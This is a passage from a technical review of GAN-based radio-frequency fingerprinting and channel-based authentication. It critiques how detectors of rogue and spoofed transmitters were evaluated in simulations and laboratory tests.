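The slope is zero at D(x) = p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_g(x)), the same optimal score as before, so changing the loss does not remove the blind spots described in the theory. The generator uses feature matching, which only requires it to match averages, so there may still be plenty of differences the discriminator can detect.

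### What 99.9% accuracy implies

RFAL's discriminator separated trusted signals from counterfeits with 99.9% accuracy. On a balanced test, no detector's accuracy can exceed 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of signal. This result therefore implies a TV of at least 2 × 0.999 − 1 = 0.998. The maximum, 1, means no overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a perfect generator would reduce to zero, must have been at least 98.9% of its maximum.

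The discriminator could therefore easily tell the counterfeits from the real signals, even though the generator was meant to imitate the trusted transmitters. If the generator had succeeded fully, the discriminator's accuracy would have been 50%.

An unbalanced test would weaken the conclusion only a little. If one signal in ten were counterfeit and every error were a missed counterfeit, 1% of the counterfeits would have got through, and the distance would still be at least 0.99.

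Counterfeits that are this easy to separate can still resemble real signals on a plot. *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* compared 1,000 real and 1,000 generated I/Q pairs, which formed clusters in similar places. It also reported a Fréchet distance of 0.0545 between real and generated signals. This measure compares the means and covariances of two datasets and is zero when both match.

Suppose the Fréchet distance of 0.0545 describes individual I/Q pairs, scaled to a variance of one, and comes entirely from a shift in the average value of I. The shift would be √0.0545, or about 0.23 standard deviations, which is hard to see in a cloud of points. But the discriminator receives 720 pairs at once. If their random variation is independent, averaging them puts real and generated blocks 0.23 × √720, or about 6.3, standard deviations apart, and a detector could reach 99.9% accuracy. Similar-looking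 plots and a small Fréchet distance therefore do not show that a generator's counterfeits are hard to detect.

The best argument for testing on generated signals is that an imitation should be harder to detect than a rogue radio that imitates no one, so a discriminator that rejects the imitations should also reject the rogue. This argument requires the imitations to be close to the trusted signals, and the rogue's signals to be further from the trusted signals in the same direction. The 99.9% figure is evidence against the first condition, and the theory gives no reason to expect the second.

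The one-feature example from the theory shows that a discriminator can separate counterfeits from trusted signals almost perfectly and still miss most of a real rogue's signals. Trusted signals follow N(0,1), so the discriminator can reach 99.9% accuracy only if the counterfeits are centred about 6.2 standard deviations away. Its threshold would be halfway, at 3.1. If a real rogue's signals were centred on 2, the discriminator would detect only 14% of them. If they were centred on −3, it would detect almost none. Lowering the threshold to 1 would raise detection of the first rogue to 84%, but the discriminator would then reject 16% of trusted signals and still miss the second rogue.

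### No rogue radio in the test

Roy and colleagues did not test either system on a real rogue radio. *Device Authentication Codes based on RF Fingerprinting using Deep Learning* criticised the 2019 conference paper for this, and *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* later made the same criticism of RFAL.

A real rogue's signal passes through the channel and the same receiver as the trusted signals, so it contains genuine receiver distortion and noise. A generated block comes straight out of a neural network. To match a trusted recording, the generator has to imitate the channel, the receiver's distortion and the noise as well as the transmitter's fingerprint, and a mistake in any of them could reveal that the block is fake.

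Counterfeits could also be detected from their sample values. An RTL-SDR produces 8-bit samples, so each I or Q value in an unprocessed recording takes one of 256 levels. A generator's output can take almost any value in between, unless the designer rounds it. In theory, that difference alone would allow near-perfect separation, even if the counterfeits were otherwise excellent. A real network might not detect so fine a pattern, but there are many other differences of this kind, and none would help detect a rogue radio.

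Transmitting the generated signals from another SDR and recording them with the same receiver would remove most of these clues. That SDR would add its own fingerprint, as any adversary's radio would, so the test would be closer to a real attack. The test would still cover only one way of making an imitation.

Generators may not learn fingerprints at all. *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (2020) found that a generator trained against one discriminator learned to fool it without learning the real fingerprints of authorised transmitters. A discriminator can learn to reject such signals without getting better at comparing hardware.

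### One very strong signal

*Device Authentication Codes based on RF Fingerprinting using Deep Learning* also pointed out that all the data in the 2019 conference paper had a signal-to-noise ratio of 45 decibels. At that level, the signal is about 32,000 times as powerful as the noise, and few receivers outside a laboratory reliably receive signals that clean.

The 5% gain mismatch from the earlier QPSK example shows how much this matters. The table gives the best accuracy a receiver could achieve in distinguishing a radio with that mismatch from one without it. The calculation assumes that the receiver knows the message and phase, the two radios are equally common, and the noise in each pair is independent.

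| Signal-to-noise ratio | From one I/Q pair | From 128 I/Q pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 45 decibels | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 20 decibels | 60% | 99.8% |
| 10 decibels | 53% | 81% |
| 0 decibels | 51% | 61% |

A single pair is enough at 45 decibels, but at 10 decibels the receiver is wrong almost one time in five even with 128 pairs. Longer blocks would reduce these errors.

Clean recordings also make the generator's task harder, because the trusted signals occupy small, sharp regions and a counterfeit has to fall inside them. Adding the same amount of noise to real and counterfeit signals blurs both and can never increase the total variation distance between them. With weaker signals, a discriminator would therefore have less information for detecting either counterfeits or real rogues.

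For comparison, *Device Authentication Codes based on RF Fingerprinting using Deep Learning* recorded its own USRPs at eleven levels between −10 and 10 decibels and included recordings of moving devices. Its detector used an autoencoder instead of a GAN, so the results do not show how RFAL would have performed under those conditions.

### Naming the eight radios

The second stage of RFAL had a more realistic test because its training and test data both came from real transmitters. Roy and colleagues compared three types of identifier. Random guessing among eight radios would be right 12.5% of the time.

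| Identifier | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| Fully connected network | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| Recurrent network | 97% | 3% |

Unlike a convolutional network, a fully connected network has a separate weight for every I and Q value. A recurrent network takes the samples in order and carries a running summary from each step to the next. The recurrent network made about a sixth as many errors as the convolutional one, but the test compared three particular networks, and a better-tuned convolutional network might have narrowed the gap.

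Carrier frequency offset may explain the ranking. It rotates the phase steadily through a block, and a network that follows the signal in order is well placed to track that rotation. If the recurrent network relied on this offset, however, the 97% would depend on a trait that drifts with temperature and that a rogue with an SDR could imitate fairly easily by adjusting its carrier frequency in software. Each radio's position in the laboratory is another possible clue, as in the experiments by Sankhe and colleagues.

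The discriminator should have had little effect on these figures. On a balanced test, an overall error rate of 0.1% means it rejected at most 0.2% of trusted signals. If the recurrent identifier was equally accurate on the trusted signals that passed, the complete system correctly identified at least 96.8% of all trusted signals.

All three identifiers performed better when the transmitters came from two manufacturers instead of one, as expected if product designs differ more than individual units do. But a higher average does not mean that the network is better at separating similar radios.

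Suppose a network identifies eight radios of the same model with 81.6% accuracy, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the seven other radios. If four of the radios were replaced with another manufacturer's model and the network never confused the two models, four-sevenths of its mistakes would disappear. Its accuracy would rise to 92.1% without it getting any better at separating radios of the same model.

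An adversary can buy the same model as the trusted devices, and the result with two manufacturers suggests that this would make its radio harder to detect as a rogue. *Device Authentication Codes based on RF Fingerprinting using Deep Learning* compared six sensors of one model that all sent the same signal. It measured the difference between the distributions of their raw values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The statistic ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 between sensors. A rogue of the same model would therefore have a distribution very close to those of the trusted devices, although longer blocks can reveal more than single values do.

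### Protecting a shared band

*Defense against PUE Attacks in DSA Networks Using GAN Based Learning* (2019) applied GANs to primary user emulation, in which an adversary imitates a licence holder to clear other users from a shared radio band. It presented two GAN-based models that emulate the licence holder in different ways, one of them using a "dumb generator".

Here the trusted transmitter is the licence holder. If the detector misses an imitation, the unlicensed radios leave the band unnecessarily and lose some transmission time. If it rejects the real licence holder, those radios keep transmitting and interfere with a service that has a legal right to the frequency. A designer would probably choose a threshold that rarely rejects the licence holder, even if it let more imitations through.

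The defence also needs recordings of the particular licence holder's equipment. An unlicensed radio would have no fingerprint to compare if it moved to a new area or if the licence holder replaced its transmitter. It could still check the type of signal, but an attacker can easily imitate that.

### Using counterfeits to train the classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, Merchant (2019) used a GAN to supply extra training examples for fingerprint classifiers. That year, Merchant and Bryan Nousain also published a paper at MILCOM, a military communications conference, on using GANs to secure fingerprinting.

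The devices in this work used IEEE 802.15.4, the low-power radio standard that ZigBee uses. Merchant first recorded seven off-the-shelf ZigBee devices outdoors in a city and in a laboratory with many levels of artificial noise. Later tests covered 25 devices and included reflections, high noise and devices absent from the classifier's training data.

Merchant's classifiers worked on error signals rather than raw I/Q samples. An error signal is the received signal minus an estimate of the ideal transmission. In the earlier QPSK example, the intended point (0.707, 0.707) became (0.742, 0.707), so the error is (0.035, 0). A long series of preprocessing steps removed trivial features and possible sources of bias, then estimated the error signal for each recording. Subtracting the ideal transmission removes most of the message and leaves mainly hardware distortion, noise and any remaining channel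 effects.

The preprocessing also corrected the carrier frequency. Merchant showed experimentally that classifiers without this step have weaknesses. RFAL's networks received raw samples, so they may have had similar weaknesses.

| | RFAL | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Eight programmable USRPs | Up to 25 off-the-shelf ZigBee devices |
| Input | Raw I/Q samples | An estimated error signal |
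| Purpose of the GAN | Its discriminator screens out impostors | Its generator supplies examples for training the classifiers |
| Counterfeits in the test | From the same GAN | Also from a GAN not used in training |

Merchant found that fingerprint classifiers trained only on real devices could not reliably reject signals from a GAN. This supports the case for a gate in RFAL, because an identifier trained only on trusted radios would probably have the same weakness. Adding GAN signals to the training data made Merchant's classifiers less vulnerable, even against signals from a different GAN.

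That last result is the better evidence for training on counterfeits, because the classifier could not succeed just by learning the quirks of one generator. But two GANs can share flaws that no radio has, such as a poor imitation of receiver noise, and a classifier might learn to recognise those. Tests with real rogues are still needed to show whether the method improves their rejection.

Merchant's classifiers could also verify a claimed identity, so in principle they could catch an insider, which would pass RFAL's gate.

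Training on counterfeits may make a discriminator worse at recognising trusted signals. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, group RFAL with defences that gain robustness but lose accuracy on clean signals. In RFAL's gate, such a loss would appear as false alarms, but the 99.9% accuracy leaves room for very few. This may be because the counterfeits were so far from the trusted signals that the discriminator could reject them without rejecting trusted signals too. With closer counterfeits, it would have to draw its boundary nearer to the trusted signals and would probably reject more of them.

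Yuan and Sahay assume that an adversary cannot mimic a transmitter's fingerprint, because reproducing another device's hardware defects is too difficult. RFAL is based on the opposite assumption, that imitation is a serious danger. Its test could not show which assumption is correct, because its imitations were poor and no radio transmitted them.

Merchant also found that a fingerprint classifier trained on recordings from one receiver performed much worse on recordings from another, because each receiver adds its own distortions. Training with several receivers helped. Merchant also trained a separate network to convert one receiver's signals into a form that the original classifier could use, and tested the method on ten commercial receivers. RFAL's recordings all came from an RTL-SDR, a low-cost receiver. Replacing that receiver could reduce both RFAL's identification accuracy and its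 discriminator's ability to recognise trusted signals.

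## Simulations of channels and waveforms

A laboratory recording mixes the effects of the transmitter, the channel and the receiver, and nobody can fully separate them afterwards. In a simulation, researchers know what each contributed, and they can change the noise level, the fading or the number of antennas while holding everything else fixed. Sklar and Wunderlich (2022), in *Feasibility of Modeling Orthogonal Frequency-Division Multiplexing Communication Signals*, add that good recordings of commercial equipment take time and money to make, and that restrictions on sharing limit who can use them, whereas a computer can produce any number of simulated signals.

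Unlike Roy and colleagues' tests, several simulations also include adversaries that do not come from the defender's own generator. These adversaries differ from the trusted transmitters in location or waveform, but not in hardware.

### A fingerprint that depends on location

St. Germain and Kragh identify transmitters by the channel, which most fingerprinting systems treat as a nuisance. A radio wave reaches the receiver both directly and by reflection, and the copies reinforce or cancel each other depending on their path lengths. If one copy travels straight to the receiver and another reflects off something behind the transmitter, moving the transmitter a quarter of a wavelength toward the receiver shortens the first path and lengthens the second. This changes the difference between the paths by half a wavelength, which can turn reinforcement into cancellation. A quarter of a wavelength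 is about 3 centimetres at 2.4 gigahertz, a common WiFi frequency, and 1.25 millimetres at 60 gigahertz.

The receiver estimates the channel from pilots, which are signals it knows in advance. If x is the pilot, y is what arrives and n is noise, then

y = Hx + n

and H is the channel state information (CSI). H has one complex number for each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas. Many modern systems use orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), which spreads the data over many narrow subcarriers, and each subcarrier has its own H.

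St. Germain and Kragh argue that CSI is harder to forge than a hardware fingerprint, because an adversary elsewhere cannot directly measure the channel between two other radios. But CSI identifies a place, so it is no longer valid once the device moves. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *APEG*, note that moving half a wavelength can clearly change the received pattern. At 60 gigahertz that is 2.5 millimetres, which a walking person covers in about two milliseconds. Vehicles or people moving nearby can also change the channel, even when both radios are still. St. Germain and Kragh therefore suggest their method for settings such as uninhabited industrial sites and remote sensor networks.

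### Fourteen trusted positions and one impostor

St. Germain and Kragh took their channels from DeepMIMO, a dataset generator that uses calculated radio paths through a model of city streets. They placed 14 trusted users 10 centimetres apart, across an intersection from a base station operating at 60 gigahertz. With four antennas at each end and 16 pilot subcarriers, each measurement contained 256 complex numbers.

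Each position had one fixed channel. The researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of it at each of 16 signal-to-noise ratios between −10 and 20 decibels, which gave 224,000 measurements. They used 70% for training and labelled about 10% of those (15,988 of 156,800) with the user's identity. The network was the semi-supervised design with an extra class for counterfeits, so its gate and identifier shared all but the last layer. The labelled measurements trained the identifier, while the whole training set and the generator's counterfeits trained the gate.

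The impostor was a fifteenth user in the middle of the group, whose channel appeared only in the test. At −10 decibels the gate accepted the impostor's signals. It improved as the noise fell, and above 4 decibels its accuracy was 100%. Each noise level had about 4,200 trusted test measurements and 1,000 from the impostor, so even a gate that accepted everything would be 81% accurate.

Naming the trusted users was easier. The table compares the GAN-trained identifier with three alternatives.

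| Identifier | Training passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained in the GAN | 20 | Above 90% for most users at −10 dB, 100% at −4 dB |
| Fully connected, trained alone | 125 | 99.93% at −10 dB, almost 100% at higher levels |
| Convolutional, trained in the GAN | 30 | Reached 100% at 6 dB |
| Convolutional, trained alone | 667 | Very similar to the first row |

GAN training reduced the number of passes but did not produce the most accurate identifier. Its main benefit was the gate, which the identifiers trained alone lacked.

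St. Germain and Kragh attribute the gate's poor performance in noise to the generator, whose fake data is closer to the real data when both are noisy. Training on all the noise levels together probably contributed too, because trusted measurements at −10 decibels scatter so widely that they may cover the impostor's channel.

The gate's behaviour also depended heavily on its architecture. A convolutional version rejected the impostor at every noise level but also rejected some trusted users, even at 20 decibels.

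At 60 gigahertz, a spacing of 10 centimetres is 20 wavelengths, so it is a less severe test than it sounds. St. Germain and Kragh cite a model in which antennas more than two wavelengths apart have sufficiently independent channels. At 2.4 gigahertz, 10 centimetres would be less than one wavelength, and neighbouring channels could be much more alike.

The impostor also did not attempt imitation, although the threat described in the paper includes adversaries with adjustable antennas and reflectors. All 16,000 of its measurements came from a single position and differed only in their noise, so they are very strong evidence that the gate could reject that position but little evidence about others.

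The simulation also kept the phase of each channel steady. In real equipment, carrier frequency offset would rotate all 256 numbers between transmissions, and a receiver would have to correct the rotation before comparing the numbers with its records.

### Comparison with simpler tests

Instead of using a GAN, a receiver could store each trusted channel and reject any measurement too far from it. St. Germain and Kragh (2020), in *Physical-Layer Authentication Using Channel State Information and Machine Learning*, tested this on a smaller problem with one subcarrier and one trusted transmitter. They created five impostors by adding fixed offsets to the trusted channel to simulate near-copies of it. With little noise, both the GAN's discriminator and a well-chosen distance threshold were 100% accurate.

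With ten times as much noise, the discriminator was 99.07% accurate and the threshold test 97.4%. Both rejected all 1,250 impostor measurements, so their only errors were false alarms. The discriminator rejected 14 of 250 trusted measurements (5.6%) and the threshold test rejected 38 (15.2%).

The design of the threshold test explains most of its false alarms. It accepted a measurement only if all 16 channel values were within three standard deviations of the stored ones. For a complex value with equal noise on each axis, the chance of falling outside that limit is exp(−4.5), or 1.1%. The chance that at least one of 16 does so is about 16%, close to the observed rate. A test that summed the 16 squared errors would combine the evidence better and be a fairer comparison for the GAN. The GAN's real advantage in this experiment was that it did not require the receiver's noise level as an input.

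In the doctoral dissertation *Adversarial Machine Learning for Physical-Layer Authentication*, St. Germain (2021) also tried the local outlier factor, a standard method that flags points in sparsely populated regions. On single-subcarrier data, it reached 100% accuracy at a lower signal-to-noise ratio than the GAN did. On the 16-subcarrier data, its accuracy was only 21.4%, even at 20 decibels. If that test had the same mix of signals as the gate's test, rejecting every signal would have scored 19%, so the method was probably rejecting nearly every trusted user. This could be due to a poor threshold as much as to a lack of information in the scores.

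### Following a moving transmitter

For moving devices, the dissertation used predicted channel values instead of a fixed fingerprint. St. Germain simulated a link with two antennas at each end, using a standard model of vehicle fading and a measurement every 0.1 milliseconds. The networks used only the magnitudes of the channel values, because phases change faster. A recurrent network predicted each measurement from the previous five, and the receiver accepted a signal if its channel was close enough to the prediction. St. Germain also trained a GAN discriminator to assess whether a new measurement plausibly followed the previous five.

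The best ordinary recurrent network was 98.1% accurate and the best GAN discriminator 98.5%. Neither accepted any of the 1,580 adversarial measurements, so all their errors were false alarms on the 395 trusted test measurements. The false-alarm rates were about 9.5% for the recurrent network and 7.5% for the GAN discriminator, a difference of roughly eight signals.

St. Germain infers that the probability of accepting an adversary is around 0.001 or less. This estimate treats the 1,580 measurements as independent, but they came from only four adversarial channels. Each channel covered less than 40 milliseconds, which is too short for three of its fastest fading cycles.

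A GAN used this way must keep retraining as the channel changes, and St. Germain proposes two discriminators that take turns making decisions. Continual updating also creates a risk because a wrongly accepted adversary's signal can become part of the reference. *Adversarially Robust MIMO Physical Layer Authentication for Non-Stationary Channels* (Khandan Boroujeni, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) updates the trusted average by giving weight β to the old value and 1 − β to the new measurement. With β = 0.9, ten spoofed measurements mistaken for trusted ones would move the average 65% of the way towards the adversary.

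Guo, Zhang and Hong (2026) address part of this problem in *Channel Prediction-Based Physical Layer Authentication under Consecutive Spoofing Attacks*. When their system rejects a packet, it feeds its own prediction back into the forecasting network in place of the suspicious measurement. This helps it follow the trusted channel through a long run of spoofed packets. They report much higher accuracy than a conventional method under simulated fading. However, a wrongly accepted packet could still distort the forecast.

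Khandan Boroujeni and colleagues use a GAN as the attacker, with a generator that imitates trusted CSI. The receiver adds up evidence over successive measurements, allows for their correlation, and postpones its decision if the total is inconclusive. The simulated attacker has an unrealistic advantage because it learns from the trusted user's CSI and delivers its counterfeit CSI straight to the receiver. A real attacker would have to transmit through its own channel, which would alter the CSI that the receiver measures.

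Cheng and colleagues' system measures a trusted neighbour's current channel and uses a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps, to predict from it what the target's channel should be. The system authenticated more accurately than recurrent networks in the same simulated streets that St. Germain and Kragh used. The target and its neighbour had to stay still while their surroundings changed.

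The decision rule in that system is also hard to use. It ranks a batch of measurements by their distance from the prediction and accepts a fixed share of them, equal to the trusted user's share of the traffic. If that share were assumed to be half, the receiver would reject half of a batch even when every signal in it was genuine. These newer systems use different channels, attackers and measures of success, so their results do not show which is best.

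### Turning a poor reconstruction into an alarm

Other simulations test whether a network trained only on normal signals can recognise an unfamiliar waveform. Ayanoglu and colleagues used a faster form of AnoGAN called f-AnoGAN. Instead of searching for the random input that best reproduces a received signal x, it trains an encoder E to estimate that input in one step. The generator G then reconstructs the signal, and the anomaly score is

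A(x) = ‖x − G(E(x))‖² + κ‖f(x) − f(G(E(x)))‖²

As in AnoGAN, the first term compares the signals, and the second compares the values f that they produce inside the discriminator. The constant κ weights the second term.

They compared this with an ordinary autoencoder, which flags a signal if its reconstruction error is more than one standard deviation above the training average. That threshold would flag about 16% of normal signals if the errors were Gaussian.

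The test used a public dataset with 11 modulation types and signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 decibels. Each network trained on one type and had to treat the other ten as anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for five of them. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) encodes data as points on a grid in the I/Q plane.

| Known modulation | f-AnoGAN | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian frequency-shift keying | 0.980 | 0.561 |
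| AM, double sideband | 0.964 | 0.899 |
| QPSK | 0.678 | 0.530 |
| 16-point QAM | 0.424 | 0.600 |
| AM, single sideband | 0.088 | 0.502 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.706 | 0.608 |

The GAN did better on nine of the 11 types. Its score of 0.088 for single-sideband AM is much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It rated the familiar signal as more suspicious than the unfamiliar one in about 91% of comparisons. Ayanoglu and colleagues attribute this failure to the signal's similarity to double-sideband AM, but similarity alone should push the score towards 0.5. Reconstruction error reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, so the score may also be low because the known signal was hard to reconstruct and many of the others were easy.

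The average of 0.706 is also the highest of five. The researchers tried five measures of how realistic and varied the GAN's output was, and for each one they saved the version that scored best during training. The lowest average was 0.520, and two were below the autoencoder's. Saving the GAN at the wrong point in training can therefore lower the average considerably. Ayanoglu and colleagues call the findings "very initial".

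Gkelias and Leung, in *GAN-Based Detection of Adversarial EM Signal Waveforms*, presented a different score at the 2022 MILCOM conference. Their generator is a chain of two autoencoders. The first reconstructs a signal x as x̂, and the second takes x̂ as its input. With E₁ and E₂ as their encoders, the parts that compress a signal, the score is

A(x) = ‖E₁(x) − E₂(x̂)‖₁

For a familiar signal, the two compressed versions should be almost the same. The discriminator improves the reconstructions during training but does not contribute to the score.

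The trusted signal was one of three kinds of simulated radar pulse, and the other two were the anomalies. With frequency-sweeping pulses as the trusted signal, AUROC was 0.981 at −18 decibels and 0.999 at 6 decibels. With plain rectangular pulses, it was 0.832 and 0.976 at the same levels. If the scores of trusted and adversarial signals followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.832 would mean detecting about 39% of adversarial signals at a 5% false-alarm rate.

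A harder test used only frequency-sweeping pulses that differed by a factor of two in duration, bandwidth or both. AUROC was between 0.994 and 1.000 at 0 decibels but fell as low as 0.706 at −18 decibels. These differences between pulses are much larger than a hardware mismatch of a few per cent.

The score has no upper limit, and Gkelias and Leung acknowledge that choosing a threshold without adversarial examples is difficult. They rescale the scores using the highest and lowest scores in the whole test set, which a working receiver would not have. A defender could use spare trusted signals to set a threshold that fixes the false-alarm rate, but would still not know the detection rate.

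Later work has moved away from GANs. *Spectrum Anomaly Detection in OFDMA Systems* (2026) compares a classifier trained on labelled examples with a variational autoencoder, and finds that the two behave differently on known and unseen jammers. *SpectrumFM* (2025) reports that a large pretrained model detected interference from a real signal generator better than an adversarial autoencoder, which is an autoencoder with an added discriminator. Interference with the same modulation as the normal signal was especially hard to detect.

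All these detectors check for an unfamiliar kind of transmission, so a rogue radio that sends the expected waveform could pass them even if its hardware fingerprint were unfamiliar.

### Which properties a generator reproduces

Sklar and Wunderlich, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured how faithfully GANs imitate OFDM signals. They trained three designs on sets of 65,536 simulated signals and checked the output against known properties. Two designs generated the samples directly, and their output deteriorated as the signals became longer and used more subcarriers. The third, STFT-GAN, generated a map of the signal's frequencies over time and performed much better on such signals. The researchers suggest this is because each point on the map represents a single subcarrier.

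| Property | STFT-GAN's output |
|---|---|
| Power at each frequency | Close match |
| Cyclic prefix (a repeated section at the start of each symbol) | Correct position |
| Variation in fading across frequencies | Close match for three channel models |
| 4- and 16-point QAM | Recognisable but blurred |
| 32- and 64-point QAM | Not clearly recovered |
| Carrier frequency offset | Rotation reproduced, but with blurred points |
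| I/Q imbalance | Not reproduced |

The blur explains several of these failures. With 16-point QAM, the training signals' points typically missed their ideal positions by 5.6% of the signal's amplitude, while the generated points missed by 16% to 20%. In a 64-point grid at the same power, each point is only about 15% of the amplitude from the nearest boundary, so errors of 16% to 20% merge neighbouring points.

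The 5% gain mismatch in the earlier QPSK example moves each point by only 3.5%. Sklar and Wunderlich tested much larger faults, with gain mismatches of 10% and 20% and phase errors of 5 and 10 degrees, and the generator reproduced neither combination.

If Roy and colleagues' generator had the same weakness, their discriminator could have rejected its counterfeits simply because they were blurred. This would plausibly explain the 99.9% accuracy, but the NIST study does not prove that this happened, because its signals and networks were different.

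Sklar and Wunderlich recommend STFT-GAN for interference tests, where power and fading matter most. They advise against using it for work that depends on the exact positions of the points, such as hardware fingerprinting.

### Faults that the model leaves out

A simulated impostor has only the faults that the modeller includes. St. Germain and Kragh placed theirs at a different position and assumed its equipment was ideal. Gkelias and Leung added noise, fading and random clock errors, but applied them to trusted and adversarial signals alike, so only the waveforms distinguished the two.

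A real rogue radio would have faults of its own, which might make it easier to detect. But real trusted radios warm up, drift and move, and a receiver that tolerates those changes must accept a wider range of signals. A simulation that omits both effects cannot show which is larger.

Failures in simulation are more informative than successes. A generator that cannot learn a 20% gain mismatch from thousands of controlled examples is unlikely to learn a smaller one from real recordings. A perfect score against one ideal impostor shows only that the method can work under the simulated conditions.

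Simulated data can still be useful for training if the network is then tested on real signals. *Practical Physical Layer Authentication for Mobile Scenarios* (2025) trains a network on synthetic channels and evaluates it both in simulation and in experiments with WiFi devices. St. Germain names live radio signals as the next step for the GAN-based system, and Gkelias and Leung also call for tests on real waveforms.

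## Laboratory tests with real rogue radios

Roy and colleagues tested their gate only on its own generator's counterfeits, and the simulated impostors had ideal hardware. Other researchers have recorded real rogue transmitters in laboratories. Several of their detectors, some with a GAN and some without, rejected about 95% or more of the rogues under good conditions. The detectors often performed much worse when the signal was weaker or the test took place on another day.

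### Seven trusted radios and two rogues

In *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting*, Dhakal, Shekhar and Kandel used 11 ADALM-PLUTO software-defined radios, one as the receiver and ten as transmitters. Seven transmitters were trusted and two were rogue. The tenth was also treated as a rogue, but only to set the detection threshold.

Each transmitter sent 19,920 OFDM frames in an indoor laboratory. The researchers kept the 72-sample header of each frame and joined every ten consecutive headers into a longer frame of 720 I/Q pairs, which gave 1,992 long frames per radio. They trained a small convolutional network on 70% of the trusted frames. The network has one layer of 32 filters, a layer of 352 units and seven outputs, one for each trusted radio. The receiver rejects a frame if the highest output score is below a threshold, and otherwise attributes it to the radio with that score.

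The researchers used the GAN only to test this defence. They trained it on the trusted recordings and used its generator to add 1,000 counterfeit frames to the test, alongside 2,790 trusted frames and 3,984 frames from the two real rogues. The defence network rejected 96.7% of the adversarial frames and accepted 97.6% of the trusted ones. It identified the correct radio for every trusted frame it accepted.

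The 96.7% detection rate combines frames from the two real rogues with counterfeits generated by the GAN. The network missed about 164 of 4,984 adversarial frames, but the researchers don't report how many of the missed frames were counterfeits. Depending on how the misses were split, the network detected between about 84% and 100% of the counterfeits, and between about 96% and 100% of the real rogue frames. The result is therefore fairly precise for the real rogues but much less so for the counterfeits.

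Two radios are also a small sample of possible rogues, however many frames they send. If a third of all radios of this model were hard to detect, two chosen at random would both be easy to detect 44% of the time. All the radios were stationary, so the network may have relied partly on their positions. Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more devices and moving ones.

### A threshold close to the maximum

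The network's scores are softmax probabilities with an added setting called the temperature, T. Softmax with temperature divides every raw score by T before converting the scores to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the earlier example with scores of 10, 5 and 5, the highest probability falls from 98.7% to 78.7% at T = 2.5. The unknown signal, with scores of −5, −10 and −10, also gets 78.7%, so raising the temperature doesn't fix the weakness described earlier.

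Dhakal and colleagues tried five temperatures and 100 evenly spaced thresholds for each. They chose a temperature of 2.5 and a threshold of 0.1987, which gave the highest F1 score on the validation data. That data included the tenth radio. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct.

That threshold looks far too low. With seven classes, the highest probability can never be below 1/7, or 0.143, so a network that was only slightly more confident than a random guess could accept a frame. The likely explanation is that the system applies softmax twice. The paper describes an output layer that already uses softmax, followed by a second softmax with temperature. The second softmax would then receive probabilities instead of raw scores. Even if the network were completely certain, with one probability of 1 and six of 0, the final score would be only

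exp(1/2.5) / (exp(1/2.5) + 6) = 0.1991

This is an inference from the description, but it would explain the threshold. All final scores would lie between 0.143 and 0.1991, and a score of 0.1987 would correspond to an original probability of about 99.4%. The detector would then be an ordinary confidence test with a strict threshold, and the temperature would have almost no effect on which frames it rejected.

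The receiver would also be easy to break by accident, because rounding the threshold to 0.20 would make it reject every frame, including trusted ones. The search for the best threshold would have been coarse, because few of the 100 candidates would fall between 99.4% and 100% certainty, where most trusted frames probably lie.

### When most alarms are false

Adversarial frames made up 64% of the test set, so nearly 99% of the alarms were correct. A working receiver would probably encounter a much smaller share of adversarial frames. In the earlier example, where one signal in 1,000 was rogue, only about one alarm in 25 was correct at these error rates. Even if 1% of frames were adversarial, a receiver handling 10,000 frames would raise about 335 alarms, of which only 97, or 29%, would be correct.

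For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.4% to just under 1% with no drop in detection. The threshold was chosen to give the best F1 on a set of frames in which 59% came from rogues. F1 depends on how common rogues are, and if they were rarer, the best F1 would usually come from a threshold that raised fewer alarms.

A receiver could also raise an alarm only after rejecting two frames from the same sender. If the errors were independent, about 94% of these alarms would be correct. But the errors may not be independent, because a radio whose fingerprint has changed as it warmed up may fail the test repeatedly.

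Abdul Razak and colleagues measured how much this matters in their ship data. Their detector keeps a running total of evidence against each sender:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + log(0.095/p_t))

p_t is the share of trusted calibration signals that look more unusual than the new one. A typical signal (p_t = 0.5) lowers the total by 1.66, though never below zero, and an unusual one (p_t = 0.01) raises it by 2.25. Six such unusual signals in a row would push the total past an alarm threshold of 11.4.

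In theory, if trusted signals are independent and their fingerprints don't change, an average of at least 21,000 of them will arrive before a false alarm at that threshold. In recordings made at least ten days after enrolment, the average was about 108. Accumulating evidence still helped to separate unknown ships from enrolled ones, with an AUROC of 0.956 over 50 signals, compared with 0.899 for the best score based on single signals.

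### Learning from known rogues

Similar accuracy is possible without a GAN at any stage. In *Deep Learning Approaches for Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization*, Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020) recorded 71 WiFi transmitters from a testbed with radios one metre apart. They gave every transmitter the same false network address so that a classifier could not identify the sender from the message. The classifier's input was the first 256 I/Q samples of each packet, which include the preamble, a standard opening sequence.

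They trained on signals from trusted transmitters and a set of known rogues, then tested on different rogues. They compared three designs:

- A discriminator with one output learns to separate trusted signals from known rogue signals.
- A K + 1 classifier, like the one in a semi-supervised GAN, learns its extra class from the known rogues instead of from counterfeits.
- A "one versus all" network has a separate yes-or-no output for each trusted transmitter. It rejects a signal if every output answers no.

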